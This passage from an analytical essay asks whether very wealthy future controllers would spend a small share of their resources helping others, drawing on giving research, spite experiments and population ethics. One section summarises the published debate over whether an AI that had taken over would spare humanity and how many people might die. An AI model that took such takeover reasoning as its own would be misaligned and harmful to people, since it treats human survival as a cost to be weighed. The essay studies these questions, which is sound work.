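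Tax data suggest a somewhat stronger response. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving*, a review of 52 studies by an American group that represents donors, finds that each extra dollar of tax benefit brings $1.30 in extra donations, so donors add 30 cents of their own. That estimate may be somewhat high. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues of which findings about giving hold up when other researchers repeat the work. The effect of price cuts held up, as did the advantage of matches over refunds, but tax relief had a smaller effect than earlier studies had claimed.

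In field experiments, people offered a lower price of giving mostly spend as much of their own money as before, as they would if they gave a fixed share of their wealth. That is enough for the modest version of the argument but not for the strong one. However, most of these experiments cut the price by half or less, while the argument is about prices that fall a thousandfold or more.

### Paying for the amount of good

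One explanation for these flat budgets is what psychologists call scope insensitivity, the tendency to offer about the same amount however much help it would buy. In the best-known demonstration, interviewers asked shoppers in two malls what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Exxon had commissioned the survey after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. One group heard that the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Karlan and List describe a similar result from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch, whose respondents would pay about as much to improve freshwater fish stocks in British Columbia as in all of Canada.

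If the bird figures describe real preferences, they count against the cheap altruism argument. The first 2,000 birds are worth four cents each, while the next 198,000 are worth $8 in total, or 0.004 cents each. Somebody with those preferences who could save birds for a cent each would spend $20 to save 2,000 and then stop. They would save the rest only if the price fell another 250-fold. This kind of altruism is satisfied sooner than most people's desire for comfort, and a controller who had it would lose interest in helping further long before running out of galaxies.

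The survey has drawn much criticism. Exxon expected to argue in court about the value of such losses, so it had an interest in discrediting surveys of this kind. A person with only $80 to spare for birds could also reasonably answer $80 however many birds were at stake. And two large surveys in 1994, which used in-person interviews and extensive visual aids, found clearly that people would pay more to protect more. However, all these surveys asked about imaginary payments. Karlan and List knew of no earlier test of scope with real money, and presented their own experiment as one. Donors who could do twice as much good per dollar gave no more than the others.

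They also give a theoretical reason why real donors might behave this way. In a large population, or with a large charity, one person's gift makes almost no difference to the total good done. The remaining motive is the "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given, which depends on the size of the gift and hardly at all on what it achieves. A controller moved by warm glow could therefore be satisfied long before its resources ran out.

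However, the laboratory students saw every price in turn and could compare them, while each of Karlan and List's donors saw only one. People may be unable to judge whether 2,000 birds is a lot until they can compare it with 200,000. Bekkers and colleagues found that unit asking, a technique in which donors think about helping one person before deciding how much to give for many, has worked in replications. A controller deciding what to do with a galaxy would presumably make comparisons first, and in that respect would be more like the students than the donors.

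A price can also fall because a charity gets better at its work. Hung, Lu and Hung (2025), in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*, pooled 386 estimates from 52 studies that use a price of this sort,

(1 − T) / (1 − A − F)

where T is the donor's tax rate and A and F are the shares of its budget that the charity spends on administration and fundraising. For a donor with a tax rate of 25 per cent, the price of a dollar's worth of charitable work is 94 cents if the charity spends a fifth of its budget on overheads, and $1.50 if it spends half. Charities with a lower price generally received more. Part of that may run the other way, since a charity that attracts large gifts can spread its office costs over more of them. Overheads are in any case a poor measure of effectiveness: by this formula a charity that runs a useless programme out of a cheap office offers excellent value.

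Telling donors what their money achieves seems to increase giving a little. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 earlier reviews covering 1,339 studies, and found that describing the impact of a gift was among the four methods with the most robust support. But the average effect of all methods was a correlation of 0.08, which accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in giving. Another of the four, drawing attention to individual beneficiaries, has since done poorly in the replications that Lake describes.

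Most donors do not look for the information either. Hung and colleagues cite an American survey in which most did not use the ratings that watchdog organisations publish. Somebody who has already decided to give $100 can often do more good without giving more money, by taking the time to find a different charity. If price were the main obstacle, people would be most responsive to this opportunity.

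### What the very rich give

All of this evidence comes from people who would notice the money they gave away. Billionaires are the closest existing example of people rich enough to give without noticing. Forethought puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion and assumes that it earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, which would give them $800 billion a year to spend without touching their capital. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, roughly 6 per cent of that income. Forethought adds that wealth and the proportion people give are hardly correlated at present, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

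The 6 per cent figure depends on the assumed return. It would be about 10 per cent of income at a return of 3 per cent a year, and about 4 per cent at a return of 8 per cent. The calculation covers only one year's gifts, so it leaves out anything today's billionaires will give away late in life or leave in their wills. It also counts all philanthropy as altruism, including gifts to put up a new building at the donor's old university.

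Ordinary American donors have also gone on giving about the same share of GDP over the past quarter of a century, though Americans became considerably richer. Karlan and List report that American giving had been at least 2 per cent of GDP since 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* puts it at $593 billion in 2024. The Service gives this as 2.9 per cent of GDP, but it is 2.0 per cent of an economy of about $29 trillion.

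These figures are limited evidence about how controllers who are millions of times richer would behave. Suppose a comfortable person owns $1 million. In the basic calculation, an agent with an altruistic weight of one in a million begins to give only when it is a million times richer than that, at $1 trillion. Nearly every billionaire has less, so if they are that selfish, their modest giving is not evidence against the argument. But it is evidence against larger weights, such as one in a thousand. An agent with that weight would begin giving at $1 billion, and with $5 billion it would give away four fifths of its wealth. Billionaires as a group give far less than that.

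The basic calculation is worse at explaining why people below the threshold give anything. Real donors give a small share of their income whether they are rich or not, which fits better with either a fixed share or a taste for giving that is easily satisfied. These two explanations lead to very different outcomes at astronomical wealth. Giving a steady 6 per cent of income would do far more good than the modest version of the argument requires, while an easily satisfied taste might do very little. We cannot tell from today's fortunes which would happen, and Forethought itself treats the calculation as weak evidence that more wealth would not greatly raise the share. It also notes that advanced technology will give the rich new ways to spend money on themselves.

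### Factory farming

If people buy help once it is cheap enough, little cheap help should be left undone. The treatment of farmed animals looks like a large counterexample. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, as Forethought points out, and by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Over that period, people in rich countries became much better able to afford kinder farming, but growing wealth evidently contributed more to an enormous rise in meat consumption than to the animals' conditions, which got worse.

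Seventy billion animals a year is about nine per person. If decent conditions added $2 to the cost of each animal, the total would be $140 billion a year, or about $18 per person. That total is less than a quarter of what Americans already give to charity. The $2 is only an illustration, since giving a hen more room and letting a pig live outdoors cost very different amounts. But even at $10 an animal, the cost would be under $90 per person.

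This shows at most that people care little about chickens, which is compatible with caring somewhat. A shopper who won't pay an extra $2 to spare a chicken weeks of misery values the chicken's relief at less than $2. If a person would pay $200 to escape something equally bad, the shopper's altruistic weight for chickens is below one in a hundred. The weight could still be above zero, such as one in a million. Some shoppers also doubt that chickens feel much, or have never thought about where the meat comes from.

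People have shown more concern for hens when voting than when shopping. Large majorities in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, at a time when most eggs sold in the United States came from such hens. The same person can sensibly buy the cheap eggs and vote for the ban, because a shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays the full difference in price to help a fraction of one hen, while a ban makes everybody pay and helps millions. Some of the neglect therefore reflects how little one buyer can do alone, and is weaker evidence of how much people care.

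A defender of the argument can also reply that people still feel an extra $2, particularly in a poor household that buys meat every week, while a controller with thousands of galaxies would not. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes factory farming as proof that people will never pay to help. But it explains only neglect that is due to cost, and some of today's neglect has other causes. Donors could do more good with money they have already decided to give, but most do not check where it would help most. Well-off shoppers could pay for better treatment of farm animals without going short of anything, yet conditions on farms worsened even as the number of such shoppers grew.

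Forethought offers another explanation for why help for the animals has taken so long. Much moral progress came about because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued their own case, and chickens can do none of these. Making it cheaper to help them would not change that. It would change the behaviour of a shopper who cares slightly about chickens and finds the kinder option a little too expensive, but not that of a shopper who gives them no weight at all. Both shoppers buy the same chicken today, so we cannot tell from sales figures how many people are of each kind.

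## Indifference and the harm done as a by-product

The suffering of chickens on factory farms is a by-product, meaning welfare or suffering that results from an activity people pursue for another reason. Nobody runs a factory farm in order to make chickens suffer. Controllers could likewise do harm on an astronomical scale without malice, even while spending a small share of their resources on doing good. Whether such a future would be good on balance depends on how much good that share achieves and on the by-products of how controllers use the rest.

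### How large the share has to be

Let s be the share of all resources that controllers spend on creating welfare for others, and let g be the welfare that each unit of that spending yields. Everything else takes the remaining share, 1 − s. Let d be the average effect on welfare of a unit spent on everything else, counting both the enjoyment of whoever spends it and any harm to others. The value of the future per unit of resources is then

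V = s g + (1 − s) d

Suppose that each unit of deliberate spending creates 1,000 units of welfare and each other unit does one unit of net harm, so that g = 1000 and d = −1. If s is 0.05 per cent, the good comes to 0.5 and the harm to almost 1, so the future is worse than nothing. If s is 0.2 per cent, the good comes to 2 and the harm is still almost 1, so the total is positive. The two balance when

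s = −d / (g − d)

which in this case is 1/1001, or just under 0.1 per cent.

The table gives the threshold share at which the total turns positive. Nobody has measured g or d, and the threshold depends heavily on both.

| Welfare per unit of deliberate spending | Side effect of −0.01 | Side effect of −1 | Side effect of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |
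| 100,000 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The percentages depend only on the ratio between the two quantities, so they repeat along the diagonals. If the average side effect is positive, the future is good even if nobody spends anything on others.

The formula shows that the modest version of the cheap altruism argument could have a true conclusion and the future could still be terrible. Suppose controllers devote a millionth of the affectable universe, or 20,000 galaxies, to happy lives. With g = 1000, the good in those galaxies offsets the harm in 20 million others. But there are nearly 20 billion others, so the total harm is about a thousand times larger than the good. For a millionth to be enough, a unit of resources deliberately used for good would have to do about a million times as much good as a unit used for other purposes does harm.

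That is more plausible than it sounds, because much of what a controller might want involves no minds. A galaxy kept as a collector's item, for example, hurts no one. If only one in a thousand units of the other resources runs minds that suffer, and each of those units does one unit of harm, the average side effect is −0.001. The threshold then falls to one in a million. At the other extreme, if all the other resources ran minds as miserable as the deliberately created ones were happy, controllers would have to devote half of all resources to doing good to break even.

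Even the sign of d is hard to settle. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future in which humanity, much as it is today, spreads through space and takes animals along. They estimated that there would be about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. The future came out good when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated the total, but bad when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominated instead. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human on the first method and a thousandth on the second. They had little confidence in the model's other assumptions either, and it leaves out digital minds.

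### Altruists with one per cent of the resources

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano guesses that altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. By their own standards, altruists must do at least as much good with each unit of resources as anybody else, because otherwise they could copy what the others were doing. They would therefore create at least 1 per cent of the value. He expects them to do many times more good per unit of resources than selfish people, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

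Suppose altruists hold 1 per cent of the resources and other people's spending also does some good. The altruists then supply most of the value if each unit they spend does more than 99 times as much good as a unit spent by others. Differences in population alone could produce such a ratio. Suppose a selfish owner keeps a galaxy of 200 billion stars for the enjoyment of a million people, while an altruist settles as many people around each star as now live around the Sun. The altruist's galaxy then holds over a thousand trillion times as many people. But selfish people might fill their galaxies for their own reasons, for instance with copies of themselves, and the ratio would then be much smaller.

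However, altruists could supply most of the good in a future that was bad overall. Christiano's examples of selfish futures are mostly empty of welfare. In one, nearly all resources support automation that experiences nothing. If the automation could suffer, d would be negative, and the altruists' 1 per cent would outweigh the suffering only if each unit they spent did more than 99 times as much good as each other unit did harm. With g = 1000, an average side effect of −5 would leave the total well above zero, but −20 would put it below zero.

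Christiano also judges outcomes by something close to the total view. Some people he knows believe that productive minds are generally morally valuable. On their view, a productive economy driven by self-interest would create a great deal of value even if no one were trying to.

### Animals and digital minds as tools

The beings most likely to suffer as a by-product are the sentient "tools" that Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe. Besides farm animals and digital workers, these could include insects spread to other planets for terraforming and simulated minds used as experimental subjects or entertainment.

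Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that deliberately created happiness could outweigh whatever the tools suffered, because the two kinds of minds are designed for different purposes. Someone making minds as tools creates as many as the task requires and gives them whatever feelings make them do it best. Someone who wants to create happiness can instead design for the intensity of the experience and the number of minds having it. They illustrate the room for improvement with the human body, which uses about a fifth of its energy on the brain. Only part of that fifth supports conscious experience, and only part of that experience is of the most intense kind. If those two parts were, say, a tenth and a hundredth, one unit of energy in 5,000 would go to peak experience, and a design that used all its energy for peak experience would be 5,000 times as efficient.

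The comparison with the human body probably makes the argument look stronger than it is for digital workers. A digital mind has no body to maintain, so most of its energy may already go to thinking. Without the factor for the body, the ratio from the same invented figures falls to 1,000. It would fall further if good lives needed friendship, freedom and variety as well as pleasure, because those are harder to mass-produce. With g = 10 and d = −1, controllers would have to devote 9 per cent of all resources to doing good.

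We don't know how digital minds used as tools would feel if nobody cared about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that evolved animals suffer more than they enjoy, but a designed digital mind need not have that balance. They also think that a maker who cared a little could probably avoid most of a tool's suffering while keeping most of its productivity, except in work that a mind does much better when it suffers.

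People have often mistreated those who could not resist them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves list slavery, factory farming and wars of conquest as cases in which the harm to the victims exceeded the gain to those who caused it. In many of these cases the gain was a modest saving or convenience. Digital minds may fare worse than farm animals have, because a program on a server shows no face and makes no sound unless somebody designs it to. If a program worked 1 per cent faster when distressed, a company that gave no weight to the distress would choose the distressed version.

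These precedents are good evidence that d could be negative. They don't refute Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who allow for widespread indifference and rely on the minority who would create happiness on purpose. But there is hardly any precedent for that minority. Today's donors give mostly to people and animals that already exist, and almost nobody spends money on creating extra happy beings for those beings' own sake. Perhaps that is only because no one can yet do it cheaply. Until someone can, the claim that a useful share of resources would go to creating such beings rests on what people say they value, whereas past behavior provides some of the evidence that tools would suffer.

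Harm can also come from preferences that are neither selfish nor cruel. Conservationists do not want wild animals to suffer, but the ecosystems they want to preserve are full of animals that starve or die of disease. A controller who loved wilderness might spread it across thousands of planets and multiply that suffering without wanting any of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see more room for compromise here than with a sadist, because nobody wants the suffering itself. A conservationist and someone who cares about wild animals could both accept a forest in which the animals were healthy.

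### Making up for harm by creating happiness elsewhere

Shulman's comparison with carbon offsets suggests a way to deal with the harm that remains. If a simulated world for entertainment does one unit of harm for each unit of resources it uses, its owner could offset that harm, at g = 1000, by devoting a thousandth as many resources to happy minds. If owners didn't care, a group with 0.1 per cent of all resources could offset the harm done by everyone else.

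A carbon offset is different from this because removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air can cancel out an emitted tonne before it warms the climate, so nobody is worse off. Making one mind happy does not reduce the suffering of another mind that the same person made miserable, just as a man's generous gifts to an orphanage do not help the servant he beats.

On the total view, the comparison with the orphanage is no objection, since only the sum of everyone's welfare matters. Somebody who holds that view might even prefer offsetting the harm to treating the victims better. Suppose running the entertainment without any suffering would take 1 per cent more resources, and altruists have 0.1 per cent of all resources. If they devote their share to preventing harm, they can protect a tenth of the victims, and V rises by 0.1. If they devote it to happy minds, V rises by 1. Prevention would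 raise V more only if it took less than 0.1 per cent more resources.

Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the total view. Nobody experiences the sum of welfare, and the victims gain nothing from the happiness of minds they will never meet. The total view also implies that a world with a vast number of lives of pure torment and enough lives barely worth living can be better than a world in which everybody is very happy. Population ethicists call this the very repugnant conclusion. Someone who rejects it could still think it good to create happy minds, but would not think that doing so makes up for hurting others.

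Other offsets avoid some of these objections. An owner could compensate the harmed mind itself, by running it afterwards in a state of great happiness. If that mind could be made as happy as a purpose-built one, this would take no more resources than creating a stranger, and the victim would have a life worth living overall. But a mind designed for work may be poor at enjoying itself. If it gained only 10 units of welfare per unit of resources, compensating it would take a tenth of the resources used for the work, which is a hundred times what the stranger's happiness would take. The owner could instead prevent an equal amount of suffering elsewhere, such as among wild animals. This would satisfy somebody who wants less suffering in total, but it would do nothing for the original victims. Entertainment might not need victims at all, if minds that enjoy acting could play the parts.

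Suffering-focused views require larger offsets or rule them out. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the threshold in the main example rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, no offset of this kind is large enough. Such views can also change the sign of d. If the tools enjoy 5 units of happiness and endure 4 of suffering per unit of resources, their net welfare is +1, but it becomes −35 if suffering counts tenfold. Controllers would then have to devote more than 3 per cent of their resources to doing good. In an example with invented numbers, Brauner and Grosse-Holz value a future under indifferent agents at −5 if happiness and suffering count equally and at −100 if suffering takes priority.

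Whatever the ethics of offsetting, somebody has to want to pay for it.

### Weak concern and no concern

An agent with an altruistic weight of b will avoid doing a harm of size H if doing so reduces its own satisfaction by less than b × H. With a weight of one in a million, it would give up to 1,000 units of its own satisfaction to avoid a billion units of harm. An agent with a weight of zero would do the same harm for even the slightest gain.

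Like the two shoppers who buy the same chicken, these agents behave alike when preventing the harm takes 2,000 units, and differ only when it takes fewer than 1,000. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued at length about a case where it would take extremely few.

### Would a powerful AI spare Earth a little sunlight?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) considered a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that was truly indifferent to sentient life. He argued that abundant energy elsewhere would not give it a reason to leave Earth alone, because it could also use the Sun and the biosphere as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

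Christiano replied in the comments that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of such an AI's resources, so even a tiny preference either way would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on aims as minor as treating fictional characters well. He doubted that anyone could be confident an AI would care less than that. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because of conflict. Soares said his post was only about complete indifference. He thought an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but would probably build an improved imitation of them.

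In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) estimates that Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, less than half a billionth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault's ability to give someone $77 is no reason to expect that he will want to. Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already had. Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault could afford fewer than three billion gifts of $77, and the money has far more possible uses than that.

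In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because others would reward it. Since a small motive might not be enough, he put the overall chance that it would save people from the AI's industrial expansion at around 70 per cent. Given a takeover, he put the chance of human extinction from any cause at about 25 per cent. John Clark Levin (2026) expected either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back before industry could kill them by accident.

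Yudkowsky and Soares replied in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that slight concern has to be of exactly the right kind. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise change them. It might also decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

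Everyone in this exchange accepts that an agent with no concern for others would give up nothing to help them, and that sparing Earth would take relatively few resources. They disagree about how often minds end up with no concern, or with concern for the wrong thing. Christiano is right that complete indifference is a strong assumption about a mind with many different wants. But his evidence comes from people, who evolved to live with one another, so it is better evidence for slight kindness in controllers descended from us than in a mind with a different origin. The worry about the wrong kind of concern matters less for the cheap altruism argument than for the people involved. If an AI replaced humanity with happier beings, the total view would count this as a gain, even though it would be a catastrophe for the people replaced.

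An indifferent agent might also leave people alive because it profits from them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, used a simple economic model to argue that a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If people could flee to a rival AI, the rivals would have to compete for them. A single AI that ruled everybody would have a stake in what they produced, as a king who lives on taxes has a stake in the harvest. The argument holds only while people produce more than the AI could get by using their land and sunlight for something else, and Yudkowsky argues that they would not. Comparative advantage implies that a productive country gains by trading with a less productive one, but not that it gains more than it would by taking the other's land. Horses were still sent to the glue factory once there were cars.

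A billionth of the resources can also be a large amount in absolute terms. Greenblatt expects that sparing people would set an AI back mainly through delay, since taking care not to kill them might postpone its expansion into space by up to a month, or at most a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. On Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, a full billionth would be 20 galaxies. A controller whose other wants saturate would hardly notice losing them. But a controller that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would weigh humanity against 20 galaxies of whatever it wanted, and its concern for people might be real but too weak to outweigh them.

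Greenblatt mentions a more ordinary way for slight concern to fail. Organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims that have little to do with their main business, because somebody has to remember and arrange even a task that takes few resources. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might manage this better than people do. If not, a controller with a positive altruistic weight could behave just like an indifferent one, because giving the matter any attention would take more resources than it was willing to use.

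Even if Christiano is right about Earth, an AI that spared humanity and did nothing more for anyone would hardly change V. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, and at least 10²¹ stars are within reach. The value of that future would depend almost entirely on what the AI did with the other stars and on whether anything there could suffer.

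## Spite, cruelty and revenge at low cost

An indifferent controller harms others only when avoiding the harm would take something it wants. A spiteful controller would spend resources on harming them, and great wealth would make cruelty easier in the same way that it makes kindness easier. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is

a ln(x) + c z

where x is what it spends on itself, z is what it spends on making others suffer, and c is the satisfaction it gets from each unit of z. This is the basic calculation again, with a cruel want in place of the kind one, so the same results follow. If a = 1 and c is one millionth, the agent does nothing to anybody until it owns a million units, and with a trillion it spends nearly all of them on cruelty. Nobody could pick out such a person today, because at ordinary levels of wealth they would never pay to hurt anyone.

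Many people wish some others well and some others ill. If both wishes are linear, the agent maximises a ln(x) + b y + c z, where x is what it spends on itself, y what it spends on helping and z what it spends on harming. It spends its whole surplus on helping if b is larger than c and on harming if c is larger, so a person only slightly more kind than cruel would do no deliberate harm. If both wishes have logarithmic returns, the agent divides its spending on others between helping and harming in the ratio of b to c, however rich it becomes. With b forty times as large as c, one unit in every 41 goes to harming people.

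The size of c depends on how much the agent wants each unit of suffering and on how much suffering a unit of resources produces. Suppose a unit of resources produces 20 times as much suffering as happiness. An agent whose preferences are linear in both will choose cruelty if it values a unit of suffering more than a twentieth as much as a unit of happiness. If suffering takes fewer resources to produce, cruelty would therefore be more common as well as more harmful.

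Three quantities decide whether deliberate spending does more good than harm across all controllers. Let r be total spending on kindness divided by total spending on cruelty. Let q be the suffering that a unit of cruel spending produces, divided by the happiness that a unit of kind spending produces. Let w be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, which is 1 if the two count equally and higher on suffering-focused views. The good exceeds the harm if

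r > q × w

### The case that kindness predominates

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that r is large. People "sometimes produce good things just because the things are good", he writes, but rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. He thinks that even the worst atrocities were typically side effects or means to some other end, and that people who committed sadistic acts may have been partly trying to keep power or show their status. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked how many people in history had been "effective anti-altruists", who love suffering as an ideal and want as much of it as possible. He expects a great many possible futures to be only slightly good or slightly bad, and some to be extremely good. He finds it hard to see how any future could be as bad as possible.

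To fill a galaxy with miserable minds that nobody watches, a controller would have to want suffering for its own sake, and want more of it without limit. Ordinary cruelty falls well short of that. A sadist who enjoys watching people suffer wants his own enjoyment, and can watch only so many victims. Someone who hates a particular enemy can be satisfied once that enemy has suffered enough. But kindness would also have to be unlimited and for its own sake to fill a galaxy with happy minds, and the motives behind much of today's giving don't meet that standard.

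Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept MacAskill's asymmetry but reject the optimism he draws from it. They argue that a terrible future could come about without anyone wanting it, because harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today and kill or injure many people, but hardly anyone could save as many. Living things and ecosystems work only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People who favour themselves and those close to them are therefore likely to do great harm to others in pursuit of smaller gains, or by mistake.

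This is a good reason to expect harmful by-products. It is a weaker reason to expect deliberate cruelty on a large scale, since wrecking a world mostly leaves it dead. A spiteful controller who wanted to fill a galaxy with suffering would have to keep the victims alive and conscious throughout, and the system that did this could also break down.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future agents' other-regarding preferences with those we would have after careful reflection. The two are parallel if they match exactly, anti-parallel if future agents see value exactly where we see disvalue, and orthogonal if future agents value things we are neutral about. Suppose that on reflection we would want a certain kind of being to be free. Future agents might well not care about such beings, but it would be strange if they particularly wanted them to be unfree. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to make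 paperclips would have no special dislike of flourishing life. Because agents could want so many different things, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that completely different preferences are far more likely than exactly opposite ones.

That reasoning shows that anti-parallel preferences are rare among all possible preferences, but it also shows that parallel ones are rare. An agent that cares about somebody's welfare can want only more of it or less, so the expectation that kindness will outweigh cruelty needs another basis. Brauner and Grosse-Holz base it partly on moral reflection, for which future agents should have more time, intelligence and knowledge than we do, and partly on what people are like now.

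Their evidence about present-day people is informal. They suggest that most people would prefer all humans or animals to be happy if nothing else were at stake, and that far fewer would prefer suffering in general. Societies have rules against hurting at least some others, but none against helping them. Cruelty and violence have declined over history, and most of the suffering that people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. Laws can also make cruelty less common than the desire for it. If 5 per cent of a society wants to hurt some powerless group and 95 per cent objects, fewer than 5 per cent will usually do it, because the majority will forbid it.

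The point about laws is weaker for controllers than for citizens, because a controller may have nobody above it to enforce them. States have also used laws to organise cruelty, including the torture of suspects and public executions. The evidence about what people want is stronger, since many large organisations exist to relieve strangers' suffering and it is hard to name one that exists to increase it.

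Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest comparing budgets. They note that some state spending clearly expresses goodwill towards others, and they can find no clear budget for ill will, except perhaps part of military spending. The comparison depends heavily on the size of that part. The world spent roughly $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024. If 1 per cent of that was spent out of hatred and the rest for security or conquest, American charitable giving alone would exceed the hateful spending by about 22 to 1. At 5 per cent, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. Counting other countries' charity and government welfare would raise both ratios, and excluding gifts that do strangers no good would lower them.

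### Forty to one, or ten to one

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a value for r only once, in a footnote where they call their figures "wild guesses". They were considering a different question: whether human survival might reduce suffering overall because our descendants could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. They assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones, while perhaps spending most of their resources on neither. They also assumed a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, in which case a quarter of altruistic spending would go to relieving what was bad there. On these figures, anti-altruists use about 2.5 per cent of the two groups' combined spending to create suffering, while altruists use, on average, about 5 per cent to relieve existing suffering,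 which is twice as much.

A critic of the essay accepted every other step but thought the ratio of altruists to anti-altruists should be at most 10 to 1. Anti-altruists would then use about 10 per cent of the resources to create suffering, while altruists would use only 4.5 per cent to relieve it. The conclusion reverses at about 20 to 1, because altruists spend a fifth of a quarter, or a twentieth, of their resources on relieving suffering.

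The critic's main reason was that civilisations that spread widely will probably value life for its own sake, and will multiply suffering as they multiply life. This worry is serious but has little to do with spite. The suffering is a by-product, so it belongs in d, the average side effect of all other spending. Anyone who also lowers r to allow for it counts it twice. If r covers only deliberate cruelty, a ratio above 10 to 1 is easier to defend than the critic suggests, although nobody has shown that it is as high as 40 to 1.

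Whether deliberate spending does more good than harm can depend on which of the two ratios holds. Suppose a unit spent on suffering does 20 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good, so that q × w = 20. At 40 to 1, every unit of cruel spending comes with 40 units of good and 20 of harm, a net gain of 20. At 10 to 1, it comes with 10 units of good and 20 of harm, a net loss of 10. The factor of 20 could arise because a unit of spending produces 20 times as much suffering as happiness, because suffering matters 20 times as much, or from a combination such as 4 and 5. If a unit of spending produces as much happiness as suffering and the two matter equally, both ratios leave a large gain.

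### Paying to destroy other people's money

Experiments show that spite is more common than these ratios might suggest. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald had people gamble for money and arbitrarily gave some of them extra. Each participant could then anonymously destroy the others' money by paying between 2 and 25 per cent of the amount destroyed. Most participants destroyed some, and the richest lost the most. Many, especially those the experimenters had put at a disadvantage, seemed to care whether the others deserved their money.

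People destroyed more when destruction became cheaper, but the price elasticity was mostly below one in absolute value. If it were one half, a hundredfold fall in price would make people destroy ten times as much while spending only a tenth as much on it. Donors in field experiments spend about the same amount whatever the price of helping. If both patterns continued at far lower prices, r would rise as kindness and cruelty both became cheaper. This is a large extrapolation from prices between 2 and 25 per cent, and the experiment also capped destruction at the amount of money the others had.

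*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, tested whether people harm others even without unfairness as an excuse. Two people each earned money by working and could destroy part of the other's earnings, though they gained no money by doing so. Destruction was rare when the victim could tell who was responsible, but when random losses hid this, people destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, used a simpler version in which people decided only once and had to pay a little to destroy money. About a tenth did so openly, and about a quarter did when they could hide it.

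These results are a reason to worry about controllers who need not fear retaliation or shame. But participants in these experiments can do little except destroy money or leave it alone, and some may destroy it out of boredom or curiosity. They also take away only a small windfall, and someone who resents a stranger's extra £5 may have no wish to see the stranger suffer.

Abundance may weaken some of the motives behind this behaviour. *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), by Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Herrmann, describes a similar experiment with herders in Namibia. Those from the area with poorer pasture were more willing to destroy another person's money. If scarcity makes people spiteful, very rich controllers might be less spiteful. But envy of somebody richer could persist at any level of wealth, since only one controller can be the richest.

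### Retribution

MacAskill's asymmetry concerns people who produce bad things because those things are bad, which leaves out people who produce suffering because they think it is good. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good even if it deters or protects nobody. Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison.

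Persson and Savulescu argue that pleasure by itself cannot attract some people and repel others, so if people respond to it differently, the cause must be something that accompanies it. For a retributivist, one such thing is guilt, which makes a murderer's happiness seem bad and his misery seem good. A person can therefore fit MacAskill's description perfectly and still pay to make someone suffer.

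Many people are ashamed of spite, but they often defend retribution after thinking hard about it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count revenge among the preferences that conflict with concern for everyone's welfare. They rely on reflection to bring future agents closer to the values we would hold if we reflected. If reflection leaves retributive beliefs in place, it will not protect the guilty, or anyone a controller wrongly believes is guilty.

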